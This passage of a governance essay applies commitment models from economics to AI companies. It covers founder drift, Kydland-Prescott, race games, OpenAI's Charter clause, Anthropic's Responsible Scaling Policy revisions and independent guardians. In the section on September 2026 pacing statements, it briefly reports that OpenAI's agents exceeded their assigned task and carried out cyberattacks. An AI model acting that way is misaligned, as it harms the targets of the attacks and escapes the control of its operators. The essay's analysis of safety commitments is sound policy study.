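Suppose instead that she gradually comes to care less about accidents, so that she now values the benefit at 7 rather than 10. A delay that starts next period is then worth 0.6 × (−8 + 7) = −0.6, and she opposes a delay no matter how far in the future it starts. A founder with present bias can bind herself on any day, as long as the rule takes effect later, but a founder whose values have changed no longer wants to. The company therefore has to adopt any protection against such a change before it happens.

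An organisation's values can also change when different people take charge, even if no individual's values change. Strotz imagined brothers whose family estate provides an income. The oldest controls it, and control passes to the next oldest when he dies. Each brother cares about the others but weighs their interests differently, so each may undo his predecessor's plan. Strotz considered an irrevocable trust as one remedy.

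### The amoral-drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how market pressure might cause a company to lose its social purpose. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small stockholders. A bidder may offer to buy such a company, planning to raise its profits by abandoning its social purpose. A stockholder may dislike the plan, but her few votes won't decide the outcome, so she feels no responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to stay in control foresee this and abandon the purpose first. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise stockholders' returns, so a company can lose its purpose even without a bidder.

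Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can resist by taking power away from stockholders, for example with unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this and so guarded against the wrong people. When it was published, both were private companies without a mass of small stockholders. The chapter argues that the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold valuable stakes in the company and whose work or computing power it can't do without.

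On this argument, an AI start-up pays partly in shares because it needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power but has little cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it. An employee on salary alone wants a stable employer and has reason to dislike risky strategies, but one with shares could make a fortune if a risky strategy succeeds, and a skilled AI researcher who loses her job can quickly find another. The price at which OpenAI staff could sell shares in early 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion about a year earlier, so their holdings nearly tripled in value. Unlike ordinary stockholders, these employees can also cripple the company by leaving, so a board with no interest in profit may have to choose between giving way to them and letting the company collapse.

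The argument about leverage is convincing, because staff who are hard to replace and ready to leave together can overrule a board whatever their reasons. The argument about motive has weaker support. The chapter's main example is the November 2023 threat by OpenAI's staff to leave, and the chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what lay behind those events. Employees might also make such a threat out of loyalty to a chief executive, or because they think the board is about to destroy their workplace. Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings, or similar companies that pay in different ways, would help show whether shares made the difference, but the chapter makes neither comparison.

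This kind of drift can also happen without anyone's values changing. Weiss argues that even guardians who care only about the public interest may yield to profit-seeking stakeholders if they think the company would otherwise fail, which would hurt the public too. Founders who restrain only themselves do not reduce this pressure. Pledging to give away most of their wealth, as Anthropic's founders have, may weaken their own interest in profit, but their employees still own shares.

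A company could try to change what those shares reward. The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, but such schemes usually run for about three years, and some harms may take much longer to appear. Whoever measures safety would also have great influence over pay. Another proposal is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Conversion would dilute everyone else's holdings, so staff and investors would lose financially if the mission were abandoned. Finding enough lenders who care enough about the mission to accept a low return would be difficult.

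Weiss thinks that capping profits, a more obvious remedy that OpenAI once used, could backfire. Owners whose gains are capped have less reason to give up value now for more later, and stricter safety standards may require that sacrifice. An investor who would give up 8 now for 10 later has no financial reason to do so if a cap limits the later sum to 7.

### Telling drift from learning

People who change a company's structure usually say they have learned something, and they may be right. The chapter accepts that OpenAI's founders turned to investors because they needed more capital to compete, and a founder who cared about the mission as much as ever could have done the same.

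The safety delay example shows why new information and changed preferences are hard to tell apart. The benefit of the delay might fall from 10 to 7 because the founder discovers that extra testing catches fewer faults than she had thought, or because she comes to care less about accidents. She launches in both cases and can give the same explanation. At date 0, she would have agreed to launch if she had known the testing would achieve so little, but she would have wanted someone to stop her if she had known only that she would come to care less.

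Nobody can put that question to the earlier founder, but some kinds of evidence come close to an answer:

- **Reasons written down in advance.** Founders can record which findings would justify loosening a rule. A later change that matches the record looks like learning. One that rests on a reason nobody mentioned before deserves more suspicion, although some discoveries really are surprises.
- **The opinion of informed people without shares.** If they see the same facts and reach the same conclusion, self-interest is a less likely explanation. Weiss warns that outsiders often know less than the founders do, so their disagreement may only reflect missing information.
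- **Changes that cost the company money.** Someone who is learning should sometimes discover that a rule is too lax. A long series of revisions that all favour revenue suggests drift, unless there is independent evidence that the original fears were exaggerated.
- **The size of the change.** A need for capital justifies raising capital. It doesn't by itself justify every concession to the people who provide it, or settle whether the company should be racing its rivals in the first place.

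A harmful launch is poor evidence that preferences have drifted, because directors who care deeply about safety can still misjudge a model. Weiss distinguishes such failures of competence from conflicts of interest.

The Philippine bank faced a simple version of this problem when clients wanted their savings early. It allowed withdrawals for medical emergencies but required a hospital bill, because a client who merely wanted the money could also claim to be ill. A founder who says a safety rule has become unnecessary can rarely produce evidence that is as easy to check.

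## When a good plan unravels although nobody's preferences change

A founder can break a sincere promise even if she is patient, keeps the same values and forecasts everything correctly. Other people act on what they expect her to do, and once they have acted, keeping the promise may no longer be her best choice. Kydland and Prescott (1977) made this argument about governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, but it applies to anyone whose promises influence other people's plans.

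### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott imagined a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build a house. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees, although these are expensive. If the government could convince everyone that it would never build dams, nobody would move in and it would not need any. But people know that it would protect the houses once they were there, so they build them, and army engineers then build the dams.

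Every decision in this story makes sense at the time. The government wants the same things before and after the houses go up, and Kydland and Prescott write that the bad result is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker may consider the entire future. But refusing to build dams was useful only for discouraging builders, and by the time the policymaker has to decide, the houses are already built.

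Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely. But if a government cancelled patents whenever inventors had finished their work, there would soon be few new inventions.

Officials' freedom to choose policy itself affects where people build. Before 1977, the argument for leaving officials free left out this effect. As the economist Stanley Fischer explains, the argument was that officials who were free to choose could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have required, so freedom seemed at least as good as any rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on a greedy government or a conflict between social groups.

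An AI company could end up like a government that says it will not protect houses on a flood plain, then protects them once people have built there. Suppose the company announces that it will halt development if its next model turns out to be dangerous. If investors and customers believe this, investors will put in less money and customers will hesitate to rely on the model. If they expect the company to carry on regardless, they will finance data centres and design products around the model. If tests then show that the model is dangerous, a halt would hurt suppliers, customers and staff as well as the company. The founder may give the danger the same weight as she did at the start and still decide to continue.

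A government can avoid having to build the dams by prohibiting the houses. The founder could similarly limit how much her company borrows and which contracts it signs before the tests are complete.

### A model of expected corner-cutting

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon later gave the argument a compact form. In their account, a central bank dislikes inflation but gains something when inflation is higher than people expected. Similar algebra can describe a founder who is tempted to cut corners on safety. Suppose she wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

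L = p² + w(y − k)², where y = a(p − e)

- **p** is how far the company cuts corners. At p = 0 it does all the testing that the founder thought right beforehand. The harm grows with the square of p, so large lapses are disproportionately bad.
- **e** is the corner-cutting that staff, funders and regulators expected when they made their own decisions.
- **y** is the gain from exceeding that expectation, and **a** is the gain per unit of surprise.
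- **k** is the gain the founder is seeking, and **w** is the weight she puts on reaching it.

In this model, a company gains from cutting corners only if others don't expect it. Staff who expect a careful employer may accept lower pay, funders may accept lower returns, and regulators may inspect less often. A company that then cuts corners saves time and money while everyone still treats it as careful. If they had expected this, staff and funders would have asked for more, regulators would have inspected more closely, and the saving would have disappeared.

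The founder chooses p after the others have formed their expectations, so she treats e as fixed. Her loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to p is zero:

2p + 2wa[a(p − e) − k] = 0

The others understand her position and can do the same calculation, so they expect exactly what she will do. Setting e equal to p makes y zero, and the equation reduces to:

p = wak

Without commitment, she cuts corners by p = wak and gains nothing from it. With a = 1, w = 0.5 and k = 2, p is 1 and her loss is 1² + 0.5 × (0 − 2)² = 3. If she could bind herself to p = 0 and the others believed her, her loss would be 0² + 0.5 × (0 − 2)² = 2. She misses the gain she wanted either way, but commitment avoids the harm from cutting corners.

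A mere promise wouldn't achieve this, as her losses in four situations make clear:

| What others expect | What the company does | Founder's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No corner-cutting (e = 0) | Keeps the promise (p = 0) | 2 |
| No corner-cutting (e = 0) | Cuts corners as far as pays (p = 0.67) | 1.33 |
| Corner-cutting (e = 1) | Cuts corners as expected (p = 1) | 3 |
| Corner-cutting (e = 1) | Keeps the promise anyway (p = 0) | 4.5 |

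A founder whom everyone trusts can reduce her loss from 2 to 1.33 by breaking her promise. Observers who realise this will expect a deviation of 0.67 instead of 0, but then her best choice rises to 0.89. Their expectation and her best choice keep rising until both reach 1. At that point she is worst off if she keeps the promise, because she still has to pay higher wages and accept closer inspection when nobody trusts her, but doesn't get the savings they assume she is making.

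Reputation can sometimes take the place of a binding rule. If the founder breaks her word at one launch, she gains 0.67. If others then expect corner-cutting at the next launch, her loss there rises from 2 to 3. She will keep her word if she gives the next launch more than two-thirds the weight of the present one. Reputation works only if people notice the lapse and another launch follows, so it protects least when a decision is so important that later ones hardly matter.

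The founder could also hand the decision to a guardian who puts less weight on the gain, which lowers w.

### How well the comparison with money fits

Like a central bank, a company makes some decisions after others have already relied on it. Staff take jobs and funders commit money before the company decides how carefully to test, and the more they trust it, the more tempted it is to disappoint them. Kydland and Prescott saw that people with power may therefore want to limit it. In their example, a majority of workers might choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists who feel safe will save more and wages will rise. A founder who needs mission-driven staff and donors could gain from limiting her own power for the same reason.

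Their practical advice also applies to a company's charter. They preferred simple rules because everyone can tell when a policymaker breaks them, and they suggested that rule changes might take effect only after two years. A binding rule can still allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule of "no flood relief, period" with one that sets different responses for different events. A founder could bind herself to a long test period and state in advance which results would shorten it.

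The comparison is weaker in other respects. Governments publish inflation figures, but outsiders can seldom see how much testing a company has skipped. Their expectations might stay wrong for years, and the company would keep receiving a gain that, in the model, comes only from surprising people. The founder's loss function also includes the harm from cutting corners, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on strangers. If she gives their losses little weight, the best commitment for her may be far too weak for the public.

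The greatest difference is competition. A company that launches two months early can win customers even if everybody expected it to. Its gain comes at the expense of rivals and doesn't depend on surprise, so it needs a different kind of model.

### Two kinds of race

Two companies each decide whether to be cautious or to race. In the tables below, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

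**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag hunt**

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. Suppose one company binds itself to caution and its rival can see that the commitment is real. The rival still races, because racing gets it 4 and caution only 3. The bound company gets 0, less than the 1 it would have got without the commitment, and the public still has to live with a racing developer.

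The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Here each company prefers caution if the other is cautious, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it wants the whole market. Both may still race because neither trusts the other. If one company makes a binding promise of caution, its rival no longer has that worry. The rival then compares a payoff of 4 for caution with 3 for racing, and becomes cautious too.

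So although self-binding would have solved the founder's problem with her staff and funders, it can make things worse for her in a race. Whether it does depends on how the rival would act if it were sure she would be cautious, and she may not know that.

### What a condition adds

A conditional commitment binds only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company could bind itself to be cautious if its rival is cautious and to race if its rival races. The rival could then no longer get 4 by racing against a cautious company. It would choose caution, because joint caution gives it 3 and a joint race gives it 1. The company must actually be bound, because once the rival is cautious, the company would get more by racing than by keeping its commitment.

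In the stag hunt, a condition protects the company from the payoff of 0 it would get if it had misjudged its rival. The condition needs no outside enforcement, since each company already wants to match the other.

The commitment works only if the rival knows about it before making its own choice. The companies also have to see each other's conduct soon enough to respond, because a company that discovers a rival's shortcut after the rival launches has already lost. Vague conditions are nearly as bad as secret ones, because a rival that can't tell what counts as caution has little reason to be cautious.

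If two companies each promise to be careful as soon as the other is, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. To end the race, one of them has to move first, or an outsider both trust has to set a date for both. Such promises are more fragile in larger groups. If ten companies each promise caution only if all the others join, a single refusal releases the other nine.

### A model of voluntary agreements

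Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled such agreements mathematically in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Two developers race through many rounds of work towards a large prize. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of safety and moves faster than a safe one, but if it wins, it risks a disaster that would destroy everything it had gained. The developers belong to a larger population whose members tend to copy successful strategies.

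In the paper's main example, an unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one. According to the paper's formulas, safe conduct prevails without outside intervention if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Between those figures, they would do better as a group if they all acted safely, but each developer has reason to act unsafely, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

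Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement applies only if both accept it. If a developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that punishes the other also loses some of its own speed. A developer that declined to sign can take risks without a penalty.

In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers made a conditional commitment. They signed the agreement, acted safely with anyone else who signed, punished anyone who broke it, and raced against anyone who refused to sign. At higher risks, developers who acted safely without any agreement did best. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers who signed and then took risks survived.

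Agreements did better than a simpler policy of punishing all unsafe conduct. They produced more safety in the middle range of risk where punishment was inefficient, and when risk was low they left developers free to take chances that benefited the group. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

Han and colleagues claim too much, though, when they write that such commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every conceivable scenario for a short race. Their measure of social benefit includes only the developers' gains and losses, so a 30% risk of disaster can count as acceptable. Including harm to everyone else would lower that threshold, perhaps by a great deal. The model also assumes that a developer can tell when its partner has cheated, and it covers only pairs of developers, with larger groups left to future work. It is also not obvious how one AI company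 would slow another down, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheater's public reputation.

The model contains no data on real companies. It adds to the payoff tables a reason to think that people could arrive at conditional caution by imitation, without anyone working out the whole game, provided that cheating is visible and leaves the cheater worse off. Real pledges by AI companies have mostly lacked both features. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although in practice they govern the most capable systems.

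### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to later agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

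OpenAI offered to stop competing with a careful leader, who could then slow down without fear of being overtaken by OpenAI. This is different from a promise to be cautious if rivals are. The promise was easy to make in 2018 and could reassure recruits, donors and other laboratories. Keeping it would mean abandoning perhaps the largest prize in business, after staff and investors had spent years planning to win it. Those plans would make the promise harder to keep, just as houses already built on a flood plain make it harder for a government to refuse flood protection.

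OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the clause, together with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". The cap changed what investors could earn. But a clause changes a company's incentives only if the company loses something by breaking it, and OpenAI kept nearly all the judgments for itself. It could decide which projects were value-aligned, what counted as close, and whether the odds were better than even. A rival could hardly know whether it qualified, so it had little reason to slow down in the hope of OpenAI's help. The clause also did not require OpenAI to check periodically whether the condition had been met.

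*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include the promise. Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI goes further. That leaves room for a joint pause but doesn't promise one, and it doesn't involve stepping aside for anyone. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had given up the commitment. Altman's post does not mention the Charter, so it is unclear whether he meant to repeal the clause or only to stop relying on it.

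He did offer a relevant reason that month. According to Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" on his personal blog and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring". If the main danger is that one group will control AGI, helping the leader finish might increase that danger. This is a respectable argument against the clause, but it hardly seems new. OpenAI had already promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and its founders still chose to include the clause.

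### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its "AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level.

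Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It describes the company's earlier commitment as one that applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

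An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Condition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
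| Competitors are careful | "strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop" such a model "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "strong evidence that a competitor has implemented a risk mitigation" that is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", though it "will not necessarily delay" |

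These conditional commitments leave a large gap. If Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless, Anthropic has promised no delay. The second condition refers to "all competitors", so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it. A careless rival is also the one most likely to rush out a dangerous model.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds and will have to use its judgment. Rivals would have just as much trouble predicting what it will do. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, a freedom that is worth having but doesn't commit the company to anything.

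### Two readings of the change

Anthropic defends the change with the reasoning of a company in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

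Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in the post announcing version 3.0. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not establish that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

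On this reading, the change was a justified response to rivals, because keeping the promise would have hurt Anthropic badly without making the world safer. Anthropic dropped the promise openly, before the strictest requirements applied, and it added new duties, including regular reports on its models' risks and, in some cases, outside reviews of those reports.

The less favourable reading is that Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts this kind of reversal. The pledge was most useful to Anthropic while staff, customers and officials were deciding whether to trust the company, and the burden of keeping it was still to come. Anthropic's founders had left another AI company, so they must have expected competition. Anthropic itself writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

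Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now doubt any laboratory's safety pledges are worth anything. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he asks. In the loss model, this kind of doubt is a rise in e, which raises the loss for every company that intends to keep a promise.

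Good reasons for the change in 2026 don't show whether anything valuable was lost, because a policymaker who builds dams for a valley where people have already settled has good reasons too. Kydland and Prescott explicitly deny that such policymakers are "stupid or evil". It would help more to know whether Anthropic's founders, had they foreseen 2026, would have wanted to be held to the pledge. If rivals were going to race whatever Anthropic did, the founders would have written a conditional pledge from the start, and the change only corrected a badly drafted promise. But if rivals would have followed a company that was sure to pause, the founders would have wanted to be bound, and the change gave up something valuable.

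There is little evidence of what rivals would have done. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which fits the stag hunt. But publishing a framework requires little sacrifice. Nobody knows whether rivals would have matched an expensive pause, because Anthropic changed the pledge before it reached the levels at which it expected compliance to be that hard.

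The wording of the new commitments is some evidence against the charitable reading. A company worried only about the prisoner's dilemma would want conditions that rivals could check, and probably an outside body to declare when they were met. Anthropic recommends such bodies for the industry, but under its own commitments, Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are careful enough. It seems to want, at least partly, to keep its options open.

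### The September 2026 statements on pacing

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had recently gone beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

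Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic would take only the first step on its own. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

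Outside evaluators working inside each company could report whether it is keeping its safety commitments, so rivals would no longer have to guess, as they did under the earlier pledges. Amodei argued that voluntary standards would work better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators". The exchange with Altman also looks like a successful stag hunt, since one company made a promise and its main rival matched it. But evaluators don't slow development, and admitting them is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model, so the exchange is only weak evidence of how the two companies would behave if a delay were at stake.

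Neither man made a commitment about his own company's pace. Their statements include no speed limit, date or condition that would trigger a delay. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." The "we" seems to mean the industry, so a company could continue at full speed and say that it was waiting for the others. Elon Musk, who also endorsed the call, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies might withhold new capabilities from the public.

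The wider agreement faces obstacles that no company can remove alone. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A company could therefore have safely promised that month to slow down if everyone else did, since it was unlikely to have to keep the promise.

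In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and also listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. One of the principles, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is a speed limit meant to prevent AI systems from taking over the improvement of AI entirely. A law would solve the problem of who goes first, because it would bind every company in a country on the same day. It would also provide the outside punishment that Han and colleagues modelled, though not for developers in countries that refuse to pass such a law.

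## Handing the decision to independent guardians

A founder whose promises people doubt can give the decision to someone who has less to gain from breaking them. Economists developed this idea for central banks, where policymakers are tempted to cause unexpected inflation because it briefly raises employment. They also found its main weaknesses, which are that a guardian may be too rigid and that whoever appointed her may overrule her.

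### The conservative central banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society can gain from appointing a central banker who cares more about stable prices, relative to employment, than the public does. People know this, so they expect less inflation and settle for smaller wage rises.

Politicians will still wish for a central banker who tolerates more inflation once wages are fixed. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* describes a Congress that complains about high interest rates and sincerely wants more inflation. It reappoints the banker anyway, because keeping him lowers the inflation people expect next time.

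A guardian of this kind has a lower w, the weight on the tempting gain in the loss function for corner-cutting. Expected corner-cutting was p = wak, so a guardian who puts half the founder's weight on the gain is expected to cut corners half as much. One who gave the gain no weight would never cut corners, which seems ideal only as long as nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose an event changes the value of speed after staff, funders and regulators have formed their expectations. The company's gain becomes:

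y = a(p − e) − s

The shock **s** is zero on average, and whoever decides sees it before choosing p. A positive shock, such as a wave of cyberattacks that the company's next model could help to stop, makes waiting out the full test period unusually harmful. A negative shock means that waiting does little harm, so the company might test for longer than planned (a negative p).

Let **v** be the decision-maker's weight on the gain, while the founder's own weight stays at w. The same calculation as before now gives:

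p = vak + vas/(1 + va²)

The first term is the corner-cutting that everyone expects, which achieves nothing. The second is the founder's response to the surprise, and she would want some response even if she could bind herself perfectly. A lower v shrinks both terms.

The table uses the earlier numbers (a = 1, k = 2, w = 0.5) and assumes that positive and negative shocks are equally likely. All losses are the founder's, measured with her own weights.

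| Who decides | Average corner-cutting | Extra corner-cutting after a shock of 3 | Average loss, shocks of size 1 | Average loss, shocks of size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder (v = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 6.00 |
| A moderate guardian (v = 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.61 | 5.49 |
| An absolute guardian (v = 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 6.50 |

The absolute guardian does best of the three when shocks are small, but when they are large, the founder would be better off with no guardian than with an absolute one. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. His example of a large shock is a war. A government at war might need inflation to reduce the real value of its debts, and a banker who cared only about prices would refuse.

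Founders who choose a guardian therefore have to guess how turbulent their industry will be and what the guardian is like. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be sure of a banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. He also suggested long or overlapping terms of office, which give officials a reason to care about later years.

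### Paying a guardian to resist

In 1995 the economist Carl Walsh proposed changing the banker's incentives instead of looking for a banker with unusual priorities. His banker shares society's aims but loses something, such as pay, in proportion to inflation. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) sets out a version of the algebra, which also applies to the founder.

With the founder's numbers, the right penalty is 2 for each unit of corner-cutting. This exactly offsets the temptation that is always present, so average corner-cutting falls to zero. The response to a shock of 3 stays at 1, the same as the founder's own. Her average loss is 2.33 with small shocks and 5.00 with large ones, lower than with any of the decision-makers in the table.

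The economist Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that a suitably low inflation target can sometimes achieve the same result. Conservative bankers may still be useful, though. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider workers who learn something about a shock before they sign their wage contracts. The temptation to inflate then varies from one period to the next, and a conservative banker can help if no central banker's contract covers every case.

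A contract like Walsh's needs a measure of performance, such as the inflation figures governments publish, but there is no published index of whether AI is benefiting humanity. A company could pay its trustees for each year without a serious accident, but a clean record may be luck, and trustees paid that way would have reason to block everything or to hide near misses.

Writing the mission into detailed rules is no easier. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor who examined Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2024, thinks a contract could ban specific transactions, such as selling assets to for-profit firms, but argues that it could never settle "which CEO to hire, or when to fire her". Founders whose mission can't be measured are mostly left with Rogoff's approach, which is to pick people with the right priorities and accept that they will sometimes respond badly to surprises.

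### Agents and trustees

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished two reasons for delegating power. One is to save effort or use someone's expertise. This calls for an agent, who should do what the person who appointed her would want. The other is to make a commitment believable. This calls for a trustee, who would be useless if she followed the appointer's instructions, because people distrust those instructions.

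Ulysses's sailors are his agents when they row where he tells them to, and his trustees when they refuse to untie him.

The distinction between agents and trustees matters for how a company treats its guardians. Frequent reviews, short contracts and bonuses may improve an agent's work, but they can make a trustee compliant. A founder who says she wants independent trustees but then removes one for being uncooperative has treated that trustee as an agent.

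Freedom from instructions also lets a trustee neglect her task or pursue another one. Tallarita argues that even a board insulated from investors needs someone to make sure it keeps to its mission. He proposes that companies publish far more about themselves and that outsiders be given the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. He concedes that designing such incentives may be impossible.

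### The relocation objection

A more basic objection is that delegation may not bind anyone. The economist Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the temptation to inflate but "merely relocate it". Applied to a founder, his argument has three premises:

1. The founder appoints a guardian because she expects to be tempted to break a promise.
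2. She keeps the power to overrule the guardian, replace her or change her terms.
3. When the temptation arrives, she will want the guardian out of the way as much as she would have wanted to break the promise herself.

If all three are true, she will use her power over the guardian, and the guardian will restrain her no better than the promise did. Staff and funders can foresee this, so the appointment does not change what they expect. Rogoff had already considered whether a central bank might be "a mere veil" for the government, and he thought the possibility was hard to dismiss.

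He answered that an independent central bank is useful even if the government can later revoke its charter, as long as revoking it takes time. Surprise inflation works only until workers renegotiate their wages, so a government that needs a year of hearings to remove the banker will miss its chance. For a company, this means that removing a guardian has to take so long that the founder no longer gains from overruling them. A six-month removal process protects a guardian who is holding back a launch for three months, but it does little for one who opposes a change that the founder would be just as happy to get next year.

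Delay also happens only if someone wants it. Rogoff noted that no member of a unanimous legislature would be eager to use their right to stall. Likewise, a waiting period may achieve little in a company where the founders, staff and investors all want the same launch.

Another answer is to rely on publicity, since outsiders who can't see skipped testing may still notice if a company dismisses a trustee. Rotondi describes models by other economists in which the public cannot fully monitor policy but can see the terms on which the banker works. In those models, the government's commitment becomes credible when it depends on the banker's terms instead of on policy. Critics replied that a government could secretly compensate the banker for any penalty. A founder could similarly offer a trustee a well-paid job later, and outsiders would not know why the trustee had become more agreeable.

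Defenders of delegation most often point to the cost of dismissal. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, examined this answer by assuming that a government pays a cost if it changes the banker's terms after announcing them. The cost rises with the square of the change. If c is the weight of that cost, his formula and the founder's numbers give average corner-cutting of:

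p = 1/(1 + 2.25c)

If dismissing the guardian has no cost, corner-cutting is 1, the same as with no guardian. It falls to 0.31 when the cost c is 1 and to 0.10 when c is 4, and it reaches zero only if the cost is infinite. A dismissal cost therefore makes a guardian useful, but a founder who can still dismiss the guardian has not fully bound herself.

Jensen also found that a guardian can make reputation a weaker check on the founder. Without a guardian, she kept her word if she gave the next launch more than two-thirds the weight of the present one. With a guardian and c = 1, that threshold rises to about 87% under his formula, because the guardian still limits corner-cutting after a breach of trust and the founder therefore has less to fear from losing her reputation.

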